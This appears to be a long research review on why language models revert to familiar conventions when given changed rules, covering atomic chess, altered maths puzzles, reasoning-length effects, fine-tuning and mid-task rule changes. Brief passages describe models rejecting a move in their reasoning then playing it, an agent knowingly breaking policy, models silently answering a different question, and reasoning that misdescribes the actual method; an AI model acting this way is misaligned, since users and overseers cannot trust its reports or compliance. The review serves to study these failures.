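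The filter may also select positions that are more dangerous under atomic rules than under standard rules. For example, a player might choose at random from 30 legal moves. Under standard rules, five of the moves lose 60 points each and the others lose none, so the average loss is 10 points. Under atomic rules, 15 of the moves lose 60 points each, so the average loss is 30. This player's ratio is 3, which is within the range for the two models, even though a player who moves at random has no chess habits.

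Alternatively, the models may understand the explosion rule but not know how to play atomic chess well. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan ran tournaments between simple chess programs that gave different weights to 11 strategic features. Six of the features helped in some of the seven chess variants tested and hurt in others, and the most important feature often changed from one variant to another. A player who has just read a new rule still has to work out which old strategies no longer apply.

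Language models can play badly even in standard chess. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games, and none beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at a human amateur level. Some models lost to an opponent that moved at random. The two models in the atomic chess study may be stronger, but a standard chess score doesn't establish how well they would calculate in a game with far less published strategy.

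Co and Konuganti's controls in *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* answer some of these concerns. Because they used identical positions, the gap can't come from differences in the number of pieces or in how the board is written. The gap also doesn't depend on using positions from standard games, since they found the same range of ratios in positions from atomic games. They also resampled the 200 positions to estimate how much the results might vary by chance, but this doesn't address bias in how the positions were chosen.

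Removing the rule is the most informative control. Performance collapsed without the explanation, so the models must have been using it when it was there. The control does not show why they still made mistakes after reading the rule, because knowing about the explosions would help both a model with a strong habit of playing standard chess and a model that is weak at atomic chess.

The effect of reasoning effort doesn't separate the explanations either, because more calculation could help a model override a habit or help an inexperienced player see an explosion coming. The results on unfiltered positions also fail to separate them. A lack of skill at atomic chess, like a habit, would be hard to see in an average over all positions, because it would matter less where a good standard move also works in atomic chess.

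It would help to measure a reversion rate, which is how often the models chose the best move in standard chess, with and without the stated rule. The average loss does not distinguish these moves from other equally bad blunders. It would also help to compare the conflict positions with atomic positions that are just as dangerous but in which the best standard move is safe. If the average loss were higher in the conflict positions, a general lack of atomic skill would not explain the difference.

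### Rejecting a move and then playing it

The models' written reasoning provides evidence a score can't. Co and Konuganti, in *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, gave the models the atomic rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a task, and had them submit moves through a software tool. Sometimes a model worked out that a move was bad under the atomic rules and submitted it anyway. Co and Konuganti call this *unpropagated refutation* because the refutation doesn't carry through to the model's choice of move.

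In the example with the queen and knight, a model might write that taking on d5 would destroy its own queen, consider other moves, and then submit the capture anyway. It would have understood the rule and foreseen the explosion, so its choice would need another explanation.

Co and Konuganti found that this was the main way the models failed to combine the parts of the task. In a paper on those failures, they conclude that the models could partly use the new rules but often failed to account for changes in what a move does and how a game ends when making their final decision. This resembles passing a comprehension check and then making a reversion error, except that both happen in the same response and concern the same move.

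When a model correctly refutes a move in its reasoning and then plays it anyway, missing skill does not explain the blunder. But an average loss also includes moves whose dangers the model never noticed, so the share of blunders that followed a correct refutation matters a great deal. Co and Konuganti identified these cases by reading the reasoning, and had to judge whether the model really rejected the move or only mentioned a drawback.

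A model may also have a sensible reason to play a move after finding a problem with it. In chess, it may see that a capture loses its queen but believe that every alternative allows checkmate. If it has misjudged the alternatives, it has made a mistake in comparing moves, not reverted to the standard rules. The clearest cases of reverting are those where the model also identified a safer move and still played the bad one.

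A useful comparison would be how often the same models reject a move in their reasoning and then play it anyway in standard chess. If they do so equally often there, the problem is a general failure to act on their own reasoning. A higher rate under atomic rules would be better evidence that they were falling back on the standard game. The written reasoning may also not fully describe how the model reached its decision. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude described a schoolbook method of addition that it had not used.

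This failure matters outside chess, whether it comes from an old habit or a lapse in the final step. Co and Konuganti compare it to an AI agent that recognizes that an action would break an organization's policy and then takes the action. The cause makes little difference to the person relying on that agent. It matters more for choosing a remedy, since a program could check the proposed action against the rule before allowing it.

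### Legal moves from unfamiliar positions

Models trained only on chess help researchers study rule-following separately from playing well. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with about 270 million parameters on roughly 525 million positions to predict the move that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, chose in each. The network received no list of legal moves, and nothing prevented it from choosing an illegal one.

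The researchers removed every training position with more pieces of a given type than a player starts with, such as three white queens. They also removed positions in which a player had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece. They then tested the network on these and other unfamiliar positions:

| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
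|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with the excluded piece combinations | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Game positions with bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row, and one of its arrangements is the swap of knights and bishops that Wu and colleagues used. The network nearly always produced a legal move from these starting positions, although none had appeared in its training. It had clearly learned more than a list of moves for familiar boards. However, it had an advantage over Wu and colleagues' language models because it was given the current board, while they had to reconstruct it from earlier moves.

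A network that rarely matches Stockfish's first choice at the start of a game can still be playing good moves, because an opening position has many of them, while a puzzle often has only one. Counting any of Stockfish's top ten choices as a match raises the Chess960 score to 88.8%, but that is too lenient. Neither the network nor Stockfish moved a pawn by only one square, which left 12 moves, so picking one of them at random would match the top ten about 83% of the time.

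Full games are a better test of strategy. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The network finished third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. But against players on Lichess, its ratings for the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest that people rely on memorized openings and so also play worse when the pieces are shuffled, while Stockfish searches for good moves in the same way in both games.

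They also tested the network on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. The network made legal moves 96% of the time but finished last in its tournament, against a version of Stockfish that supports variants. This shows that a player can make legal moves in an unfamiliar game and still play it badly, as the missing-skill explanation for the atomic results requires. The later conference version, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, also distinguishes reliable rule-following from more limited strategy.

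Horde also shows how a habit from standard chess can look like adaptation. The network won 76 of 250 games as Black but only 31 of 250 as White, even though Black's aim was the one that had changed. The network had no information about the new aim, because its only input is the position on the board. Taking pieces is usually good in standard chess and happens to be what Black needs in Horde, but in atomic chess the same habit can destroy the player's own queen.

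None of these results therefore measures how well a model follows a stated rule. The chess network applied what it had learned to new positions, or to a game whose aim it had no way to detect. Unlike the chess network, a language model can be told that the rules have changed, so its failures raise the question of why the instruction did not change its choice.

### The same position with a different appearance

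Changing how a position looks can also make a model fail, even when the rules stay the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to evaluate chess positions and rotated or reflected versions of them. Rotating the board by 180° doesn't change who is winning if the position has no pawns and neither player can castle. With pawns it could, because they move in only one direction.

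The models receive positions in a standard notation that lists the board one row at a time, from the top. Uppercase letters stand for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. For example, `7k/8/8/8/8/8/8/R3K3` places a white rook and king on the bottom row and a black king in the top right corner. Rotating the board gives `3K3R/8/8/8/8/8/8/k7`, which is the first string written backwards. White has the same winning advantage in both positions.

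Hu and colleagues counted two evaluations as consistent if they differed by no more than three pawns, about the value of a knight or bishop. The most consistent model met this standard on only 10.6% of 500 rotated pairs, and the least consistent on 1.6%. Models were more consistent on left-right reflections, which keep White's pieces in their usual rows, and three met the standard on more than 70% of those pairs.

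The models often misread the rotated boards. Together, the six models declined to evaluate 355 of the original positions and 1,367 of the rotated ones. In 818 of the rotated cases, they reported more than one king for one side, although each side had exactly one. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a pattern in which White's pieces appear near the end of the notation and Black's near the beginning.

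This is also a kind of prior, but about how positions usually look. The difference affects what counts as an error. Rotating a position doesn't change its correct evaluation, so a model is wrong to change its answer, whereas the correct move does change in an atomic conflict position, so a model is wrong to keep its answer. A model that called every position equal would pass the rotation test without understanding chess, so Hu and colleagues also compared the evaluations with Stockfish's.

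The researchers created the positions for the rotated boards by playing random moves from the start of a game and then removing all the pawns, so the unusual piece placements may have added to the models' difficulties. Five of the six models also answered without writing out any reasoning first. The results show that these models had trouble reading rotated boards when they answered directly, but not whether they could have read them correctly after writing out their reasoning.

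GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average difference between rotated evaluations, about 25 pawns, but that average covered 366 pairs. DeepSeek's smaller average covered only 32, because most of its other pairs included a claim of forced checkmate or lacked an evaluation. The average excluded these failures, just as other tests exclude unreadable answers.

Changing a game's appearance doesn't always cause trouble. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes tests in which models played tic-tac-toe under disguised rules that kept the same possible games and outcomes. In a well-known disguise of this kind, players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. Arranging the numbers in a magic square turns the game back into tic-tac-toe.

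Performance in those tests stayed largely the same. Summaries of the models' reasoning show that they often recognized the hidden game, so they could have used memorized positions. Success in a disguised game is therefore evidence that a model can recognize the game despite unfamiliar wording, but it doesn't show that the model can play without relying on memory. Tic-tac-toe is also much simpler than chess, and the models played it imperfectly even when it wasn't disguised.

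A tester could combine the two kinds of change by rotating pawnless atomic chess positions. If the familiar look of a position prompts a model to play the best standard move, the unusual layout should make that mistake less common, even if the model plays worse overall. If the model instead lacks skill at atomic chess, there is no reason to expect rotation to reduce that mistake more than its other blunders.

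## What longer reasoning and training change

A chain of thought can help a model follow a stated rule because the model reads its earlier steps as it writes the next one. For example, a model adding 27 + 62 in base 9 might start by writing that 7 + 2 makes nine, so the units digit is 0 and 1 carries. It can then refer back to this use of the rule when it reaches the next column. But if it starts by writing 9 in the units column, as it would in base 10, the rest of the sum will probably be in base 10 too. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to check the rule but also to drift into a solution it has seen many times.

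In 2023, Wu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to their prompts, which helped in most cases. However, it substantially lowered PaLM-2's addition scores in bases 10 and 16, and it made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at placing fingers for chords on instruments with the usual tuning. Most of these tasks used the usual conventions, so writing out steps made the models worse at something familiar. Besides memorized answers, they suggest "overthinking" as a cause, in which a request for steps leads the model to treat an easy question as a hard one.

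Good step-by-step reasoning on the default task did not guarantee that a model would adapt to changed conventions. In a task about compass directions, GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting scored highest under the usual coordinates but dropped the most when the directions changed. These results come from models that wrote short workings on request. Developers have since trained reasoning models to write much longer ones.

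### Familiar problems with an unusual condition

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on well-known problems with one condition changed or added. One classic puzzle gives a 3-gallon and a 5-gallon jug and asks for 4 gallons, which requires a series of pourings. The modified version gives jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons and asks for exactly 3 gallons, so the solver only has to fill the 3-gallon jug.

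The set has 80 puzzles of this kind, built on ten classic ideas, and 84 maths problems. The maths problems come from AIME, an American school competition, and the hardest level of a collection called MATH500. A small OpenAI model proposed five changes to each of 220 original problems, and a stronger one discarded changes that were contradictory or unsolvable, or that had no effect on the solution. A person with mathematical training checked the rest.

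One of the resulting items asks for the minimum of x⁴ + 4y² + 4z⁴, where x, y and z are positive and xyz = 2, and adds the condition x = 1. Without that condition the answer is 16. To see this, split 4y² in half to get four terms: x⁴, 2y², 2y² and 4z⁴. The average of positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, which here is

(16x⁴y⁴z⁴)^(1/4) = 2xyz = 4.

The four terms therefore add up to at least 16, and they reach 16 when x and y are √2 and z is 1. The condition x = 1 rules that out. With x = 1, y must be 2/z, and the expression becomes

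1 + 16/z² + 4z⁴.

Its slope is −32/z³ + 16z³, which is zero when z⁶ = 2. The minimum is then 1 + 12 × 2^(2/3), or about 20.05. A model that answers 16 has made a reversion error.

This problem tests something slightly different from a base-9 sum, because the rules of algebra are the same in both versions. The model has to give up a familiar default solution because of a condition in the prompt.

Three of the six maths items that Jang and colleagues print have faulty questions or answer keys. One key accepts x = −1 as a solution of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, although x = −1 makes the denominator zero. Another gives 1/36 as the smallest value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. The third item asks for a smallest value that does not exist. Faults like the first could bias the comparison by penalising models that check their solutions.

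### Reasoning models against their ordinary counterparts

Jang and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. Some of the pairs are a single model with its reasoning mode switched off and on. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison is between shorter and longer workings. The models answered each question 16 times, with these average scores, in percent:

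| Ordinary → reasoning | AIME variants | MATH500 variants | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, mode off → on | 43.4 → 29.6 | 47.1 → 30.6 | 67.7 → 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, mode off → on | 42.7 → 20.8 | 53.5 → 23.3 | 64.5 → 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mode off → on | 50.7 → 46.7 | 36.0 → 32.0 | 73.3 → 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mode off → on | 52.2 → 46.1 | 49.8 → 48.0 | 65.9 → 65.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 45.6 → 39.7 | 47.0 → 38.0 | 54.0 → 50.6 |
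| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 45.8 → 42.5 | 40.9 → 34.8 | 30.2 → 38.4 |

The reasoning version scored lower in 17 of these 18 comparisons, but many of the differences are within the margin of error, which is about six or seven points for the maths problems. The large drops were in the two Qwen3 models and in Claude on the puzzles. The same model answered both ways in those cases, so differences in size or training data can't explain the drops. Gemini's reasoning mode made almost no difference on the puzzles. Longer reasoning evidently hurt some models much more than others on these items. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

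OpenAI's o4-mini also scored below the company's ordinary models, but its score in the main comparison matches its score at the lowest reasoning setting. At higher settings, its accuracy on the MATH500 variants rose from 26.5% to 38.5%, about level with the ordinary ChatGPT-4o.

Jang and colleagues sort the ways models override a condition into three classes. In *interpretation overload*, the model considers several readings of a plain sentence and may switch between them as it works. One puzzle about breeding rabbits describes the first pair as permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. One reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be temporarily infertile, and produced the Fibonacci sequence, which is the answer to the usual puzzle.

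In *input distrust*, the model treats the condition as a typing error or a mistranslation. When a prompt explicitly stated that its puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, the model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In *partial instruction attention*, the model uses only some of the instructions, often the last or most noticeable ones.

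Input distrust is sometimes reasonable, since a reader could take the jug puzzle, like the redefined NAND gate, for a mistake. The sensible response is to mention the doubt and answer the question as written, or to give both answers. If the model silently solves a different problem, the user can't tell that it changed the question.

### Whether the models had understood the condition

To separate misunderstanding from overriding, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether they contained any step like those in the correct solution. They then calculated

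adjusted accuracy = (correct responses that pass this check) ÷ (all responses that pass it).

With reasoning on, 96% of Qwen3-32B's puzzle responses passed the check for relevance to the changed puzzle, but only 37% of all its answers were correct. Most of its wrong answers therefore came after it had written something relevant, which supports the claim that it overrode conditions it had noticed.

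The check is less fair for comparing models. A short response may end within 15 paragraphs, so the judge sees the whole solution and will probably judge it correctly. A long response can pass because it opens well, even if it goes wrong later. The adjusted score would then favour models that write less.

The choice of score changes some conclusions. Jang and colleagues also tested models that other groups had built by training Qwen2.5 for reasoning, and report that the original Qwen2.5 models mostly had the highest adjusted accuracy. But Sky-T1, which started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, got more of the AIME variants right than the original (52.2% against 45.8%), although its adjusted accuracy was lower (56.6% against 59.1%). These comparisons are weak evidence that training for reasoning makes a model ignore conditions. The Qwen3 results are stronger evidence because they also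 appear in the plain scores.

Jang and colleagues also measured how closely each paragraph of a response resembled the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy dropped sharply when more than about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution. In wrong answers from reasoning models, this share tended to increase as the response went on, which suggests that many of these responses started well and went wrong later. This doesn't prove that the drift caused the errors, because a response that ends with the original answer will naturally resemble the original solution.

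### When the rule is hidden

Reasoning models also did worse in games whose rules they had to infer. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave eight models short records of play from chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game. Some rules were close to the usual ones and others were invented. In blackjack, for instance, three cards of one suit in sequence might win automatically. The models had to describe the rules, and GPT-4o judged whether each description matched the real rule.

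Most models identified more than 90% of the normal rules. On one of the invented chess rules, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. The gaps were similar in the other games.

Inferring a hidden rule is a different task from obeying a stated one. For example, one invented chess piece moves any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. If it moves two squares forward and one diagonally, it ends up three squares forward and one across, which also looks like a stretched knight's move. A model that sees only a few moves may infer a reasonable but wrong rule. When the prompt specifies base 9, however, the rule is stated, and an answer of 89 contradicts it because base 9 has no digit 9.

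The pairs of models are also poorly matched. Jin and colleagues compared the full DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The QwQ model they used also had 32 billion parameters, and Grok-3-Mini was the small version in its series. GPT-4o judged the answers and was also one of the ordinary models in the test. These reasoning models did badly at the games, but the results don't show that reasoning was the cause.

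Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how extra steps could do harm. They treat the model's current answer as a point some distance from the truth. If e is that error after step k, then

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ + γₖεₖ,

where γ is the weight the model gives to the new step, α is how relevant the step is, and ε is random noise. With γ = 0.5 and a perfectly relevant step (α = 1), an error of 10 shrinks to 5 before noise. With a misleading step (α = −0.5), it grows to 12.5, and another such step takes it to about 15.6.

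From this they conclude that the expected error first falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is a best length. That does not follow if every step has the same weight and the same average relevance and noise. The expected squared error after each step is then a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant, so it either only falls or only rises. For the error to fall and then rise, later steps must be worse than earlier ones or have more weight. Drifting toward a familiar solution would have that effect, but the drift is an assumption built into the equation, so the equation can't be used to show that it happens.

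### Reinforcement learning and the order of operations

Developers usually produce reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Nearly all of those problems follow the usual rules, so this training might also strengthen the prior. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, on the MATH problem collection. They then tested the models on problems with contrary-to-fact rules.

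The control set contains ordinary MATH problems, split equally among five difficulty levels so that easy problems don't dominate the average. To make the altered set, Gemini 2.5 Pro took some of these problems, found the main rule in each, replaced it with an invented one, and wrote a new question and solution. An answer counted as correct only if it applied the invented rule and no other. The larger model scored 74.8% on the control set and 41.2% on the altered set, while the smaller one scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

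In one altered problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division. The function is

f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2),

and the question is its value at x = 0. Under the stated order, the subtraction in the numerator comes first, giving 3 × (0 − 2) = −6. The denominator is 0 − 2 = −2, so the answer is 3. The model multiplied first, as usual, which gave −2 in the numerator and a final answer of 1. This is a clear reversion error, since 1 is what the ordinary order gives.

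Another, less clear example redefines the number of divisors of 12 as 3 + 2 = 5, adding two numbers that the usual formula multiplies to get 3 × 2 = 6. The model answered 6. But 12 still has six divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12), so a model could notice the changed formula and reject it as false.

Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% unambiguous and 95% solvable. Flawed problems therefore account for only a small part of the drops of 28 and 34 points, though the altered problems may still be harder than the originals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call the order-of-operations example "definitive evidence" that the model recites what it knows, but one example isn't enough to establish how many of the errors came from reverting to the familiar convention.

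The experiment also can't show that reinforcement learning caused the drop, because it doesn't include the models' scores on the altered set before training. The original models might have done just as badly with the invented rules. Training raised their scores on the standard MATH test only modestly, from 68.8% to 74.0% for the larger model and from 62.2% to 64.6% for the smaller.

In a separate experiment, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared performance before and after training, changing the kind of problem but not the rules. They trained on 2,000 very similar problems and tested on five groups that were progressively less similar. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 points on the closest group and lost 2.5 on the most distant. Narrow training may therefore worsen performance on less similar problems, but each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems.

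### Training a false rule into the model

Researchers can train a model to use different arithmetic instead of asking it to override ordinary arithmetic. In *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 examples of false sums such as 4 + 6 = 12, then tested them on word problems, which had not appeared in the fine-tuning. If a farmer has 4 cows and buys 6 more, a model that turns the story into 4 + 6 and applies its new rule should answer 12, while a model that has only memorized false equations should still answer 10.

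One group of rules changed the digits. For example, 1 became 2, 2 became 3, and so on up to 9, which became 1, while 0 stayed the same. Under this rule, 42 and 14 stand for 31 and 93, whose ordinary sum, 124, is written as 235. Another group changed the operations, so that a + b meant a + b + k, with k equal to 3, 5 or 7. Subtraction became a − b − k so that it still reversed addition.

The models learned the digit rules with over 90% accuracy and generally got more than 80% of the word problems right. They also applied the changed operations to word problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues had trained the models to answer without writing out the calculation, so the models could not first write an equation like those in the training data. The results are good evidence that the models use some of the same mechanisms for word problems and plain arithmetic.

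Larger models were better at transferring difficult rules from bare sums to word problems. When a + b meant a² + b, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 20 percentage points less accurate on word problems than on bare sums, and a 3-billion-parameter one was 62 points less accurate. The new rules also carried over to sums shown as pictures, though the fine-tuning had used only text. The better of two vision models scored 91.5% on pictures of sums that used the new rules, compared with 96.0% on pictures of ordinary sums.

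A model could get many of these answers by doing ordinary addition and then adding the constant, just as it can add in base 7 by converting to base 10. The transfer shows that the model applied the constant in a new setting, but it doesn't show that the model had a new way of adding.

More importantly, the prompts didn't state the rule. The fine-tuning changed the model's default, so there was no longer a conflict between habit and instruction. Success with one permanent rule doesn't show that a model can switch between base 9 and base 10 from one question to the next, as a user might need. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on prompts that each required finding a different rule, transfer was much poorer.

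### Knowing when to override

*LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested switching more directly, though with contrary facts instead of contrary rules. One question is which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer it, the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris.

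In one study, researchers gave GPT-4o a premise about causes, followed by a yes-or-no question. Some premises contradicted what the model knew, for example by stating that heavy rain makes deserts expand. Others were irrelevant, such as a statement about fatty food before a question about rain and floods. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored about 50% when the premise contradicted its knowledge, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning on 160 examples with written explanations raised that score to about 75%, and raised accuracy with irrelevant premises from about 75% to 90%.

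Fine-tuning therefore helped GPT-4o in both cases, but the evidence of damage comes from smaller models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters got worse at ignoring irrelevant premises after fine-tuning. To study the cause, Yamin and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on invented facts until it could combine two of them with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions with contrary premises, some relevant and some not.

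The network soon learned to use relevant premises, but it kept giving wrong answers when the premise was irrelevant. It seemed to have learned to override its stored facts whenever a premise appeared. For example, the premise that Paris is in Italy might change its answer about where Big Ben is.

Yamin and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar form of the questions had caused the problem. When they fine-tuned the network only on irrelevant premises, it answered almost perfectly, so the form alone was not the cause. The network had difficulty learning when a premise should replace a stored fact. Including contrary premises in the original training avoided this difficulty. The network then handled both kinds of question well but learned ordinary facts more slowly.

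This is a small artificial network, and GPT-4o's improvement suggests that its failure may not carry over to large models. The failure still shows why a test of training should include questions where the new rule does not apply. Without them, a model that always abandons the default would look like one that follows instructions.

### What each remedy repairs

Better prompts can supply a missing method, as Wu and colleagues' worked examples of base-8 addition did, or make clear that an odd condition is deliberate. Jang and colleagues tried the latter by telling Qwen3-32B that the question contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. They also cut its reasoning short at a fixed number of tokens and made it answer at once. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the most effective of their three hints.

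| Condition | AIME variants | AIME originals | MATH500 variants | MATH500 originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off at 2,000 tokens | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Cut off at 6,000 (AIME) or 4,000 (MATH500) | 39.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| Cut off at 10,000 (AIME) or 6,000 (MATH500) | 36.0 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| Usual reasoning | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| Usual reasoning with the hint | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |

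As the reasoning limit rose, accuracy increased on the original problems and fell on the altered ones. The model seems to have reached some of the right answers early and then abandoned them as it kept reasoning. The altered problems may need less reasoning, but that would not explain why accuracy fell. A strict limit is still a poor remedy, because it lowered accuracy on the original AIME problems by 44 points.

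The hint raised scores on the altered problems by 10 to 13 points and did not lower scores on the originals. Jang and colleagues stress that the models still fell back on familiar solutions, and more than half of the answers did remain wrong. But the improvement took only one extra instruction, and it suggests that doubt about the user's meaning caused some of the errors.

Longer reasoning helps more when the changed rule takes work to apply. In atomic chess, where a player has to trace the effects of each explosion, higher reasoning effort narrowed the gap without closing it. In the jug puzzle, the new condition removes the work, and a long search leads back to the classic puzzle. This would explain why extra reasoning helps on some tests and hurts on others. The model matters as well as the task, since o4-mini improved with more effort on the same altered problems that gave Qwen3 trouble.

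Fine-tuning can make a model reliable at a particular rule, even outside the format used in training. That suits a system that will always work under the same unusual convention. If users will state different rules, developers would need to train on prompts with and without a changed rule, then test on rules left out of training. They would also need to test the ordinary task, because a smaller gap between default and variant scores is not an improvement if it comes from a lower default score.

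## When the rules change during a task

In a base-9 sum or a game of atomic chess, the prompt states the rule at the start, and the rule stays the same throughout. In many jobs, the rules are less stable. An *agent* is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a calendar or a command line. If a company revises its refund policy while its agent is halfway through a queue of claims, the agent faces a *mid-task rule change*. By then it has applied the old policy several times, and it reads its record of those decisions before making the next one.

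Tests with a fixed rule measure how well a model sets aside a habit from training when the prompt tells it to. They don't measure whether it would detect an unannounced rule change, or stop following a rule it had been using earlier in the task.

### Two questions about a change

Does someone announce the change, or does the agent have to notice it? And does the old rule come from training, or from earlier in the task? The answers give four kinds of change:

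| | Old rule comes from training | Old rule comes from earlier in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Someone announces the change | The prompt asks for base 9, but most text uses base 10 | A user who asked for base 8 now asks for base 9 |
| The agent must notice the change | A folder that normally accepts new files turns out to be read-only | A calendar service renames a field that the agent has already used |

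In nearly all rule variants, an announced rule conflicts with a default the model learned in training. O'Brien et al. and Jin et al. hid the rule in some of their prompts, but even then it stayed the same throughout the task.

Failures to follow a changed rule have different causes and remedies. A model that keeps following the old rule after an announced change has the information it needs but doesn't use it, whereas after a silent change it may have no reason to suspect that the rule is different. A habit from training is present in every conversation, but a rule from earlier in the task is only in the text the model is reading, so starting a new conversation removes it.

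### One sum with three telling answers

Suppose an agent has been adding numbers in base 8, and the user tells it to use base 9 from now on. The next sum is 27 + 62. In base 8, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is one eight and one unit, so you write 1 and carry 1. The next column also makes nine, which gives 111. An agent that answers 111 is still following the earlier rule, one that answers 89 has gone back to its trained default of base 10, and one that answers 100 has followed the new rule.

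The items need more care than in an ordinary base-9 test. The sum 27 + 61 is 110 in base 8 but 88 in both base 9 and base 10, so an agent could get the base-9 answer right by adding in base 10. Of the 3,136 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers that use only the digits 0 to 7, 1,932, or about 62%, have a different sum in each base. The comprehension check needs two questions to tell the three bases apart, because the number after 7 is 10 in base 8 but 8 in the other two, and the number after 8 is 10 in base 9 but 9 in base 10.

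A tester would also run the same sums in conversations that use base 9 from the start. The results might look like this:

| 100 sums with three different answers | New rule | Trained default | Earlier rule | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9 from the start | 88 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Base 8 first, then base 9 | 70 | 4 | 22 | 4 |

In this invented case, the fixed-rule test overestimates the agent's accuracy after the switch by 18 points. Reversion to base 10 becomes rarer, perhaps because the agent had already stopped using base 10 when it began using base 8. A tester who counted only base-10 answers, such as 89, would conclude that the agent had improved.

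*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) uses a measure much like the count of 111s. The researchers took a recorded moment from an agent's work, left everything else in the prompt as it was, and replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. They then sampled five responses and calculated

persistence = (responses that repeat the recorded action) ÷ (all responses).

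If the task used to ask for blue and now asks for red, choosing blue again counts as persistence. One possible reason an agent might do this is that the text after the task description can also carry information about the old task, which remains when the instruction is replaced. Similarly, a page of base-8 sums stays in the context after the instruction changes to base 9.

### Rules that a player can push around

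In *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game by Arvi Teikari, the rules are spelled out on the board in word blocks that the player can push. Each rule is three blocks in a line, such as WALL IS STOP. Pushing one of these blocks out of line cancels the rule, so the player can walk through walls. Forming ROCK IS YOU gives the player control of the rocks.

In January 2026, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, used the game to test how well models follow rules that contradict the usual meanings of words. They made levels in three tiers:

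- **Familiar rules.** Walls stop the player and keys open things.
- **Contrary rules.** Lava may be safe, or the player may be a wall.
- **Changing rules.** The player has to alter the rules partway through, for example by forming WALL IS PASS to escape and then breaking it up to block a pursuer.

Before having models play whole levels, they examined single moves in 45 scenarios in which the rules conflicted with ordinary expectations. They marked one move that followed from the rules on the board and another that fitted the usual meanings, then calculated

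ΔP = P(rule-based move) − P(prior-based move).

If a model gives a 15% probability to crossing safe lava and 33% to avoiding it, ΔP is −0.18. A negative score means that the model favours the familiar meaning. The prompts described the rules either in ordinary sentences or in a form like program code, in which the entry for "Wall" has the value "You". The average scores were:

| Models, from smallest to largest | Ordinary sentences | Code |
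|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 12B | 0.155, 0.030, −0.112 | 0.018, 0.091, 0.180 |
| Qwen 0.6B, 8B, 32B | 0.484, 0.172, 0.089 | 0.098, 0.160, 0.252 |
| Llama-3 1B, 8B, 70B | −0.098, −0.157, −0.183 | 0.091, 0.223, 0.290 |

With ordinary sentences, larger models did worse in every family, which is inverse scaling. With code, they did better, and Llama-3-70B went from −0.18 to +0.29. Xu and colleagues conclude that ordinary language triggers learned associations with words such as "lava", and that code suppresses them.

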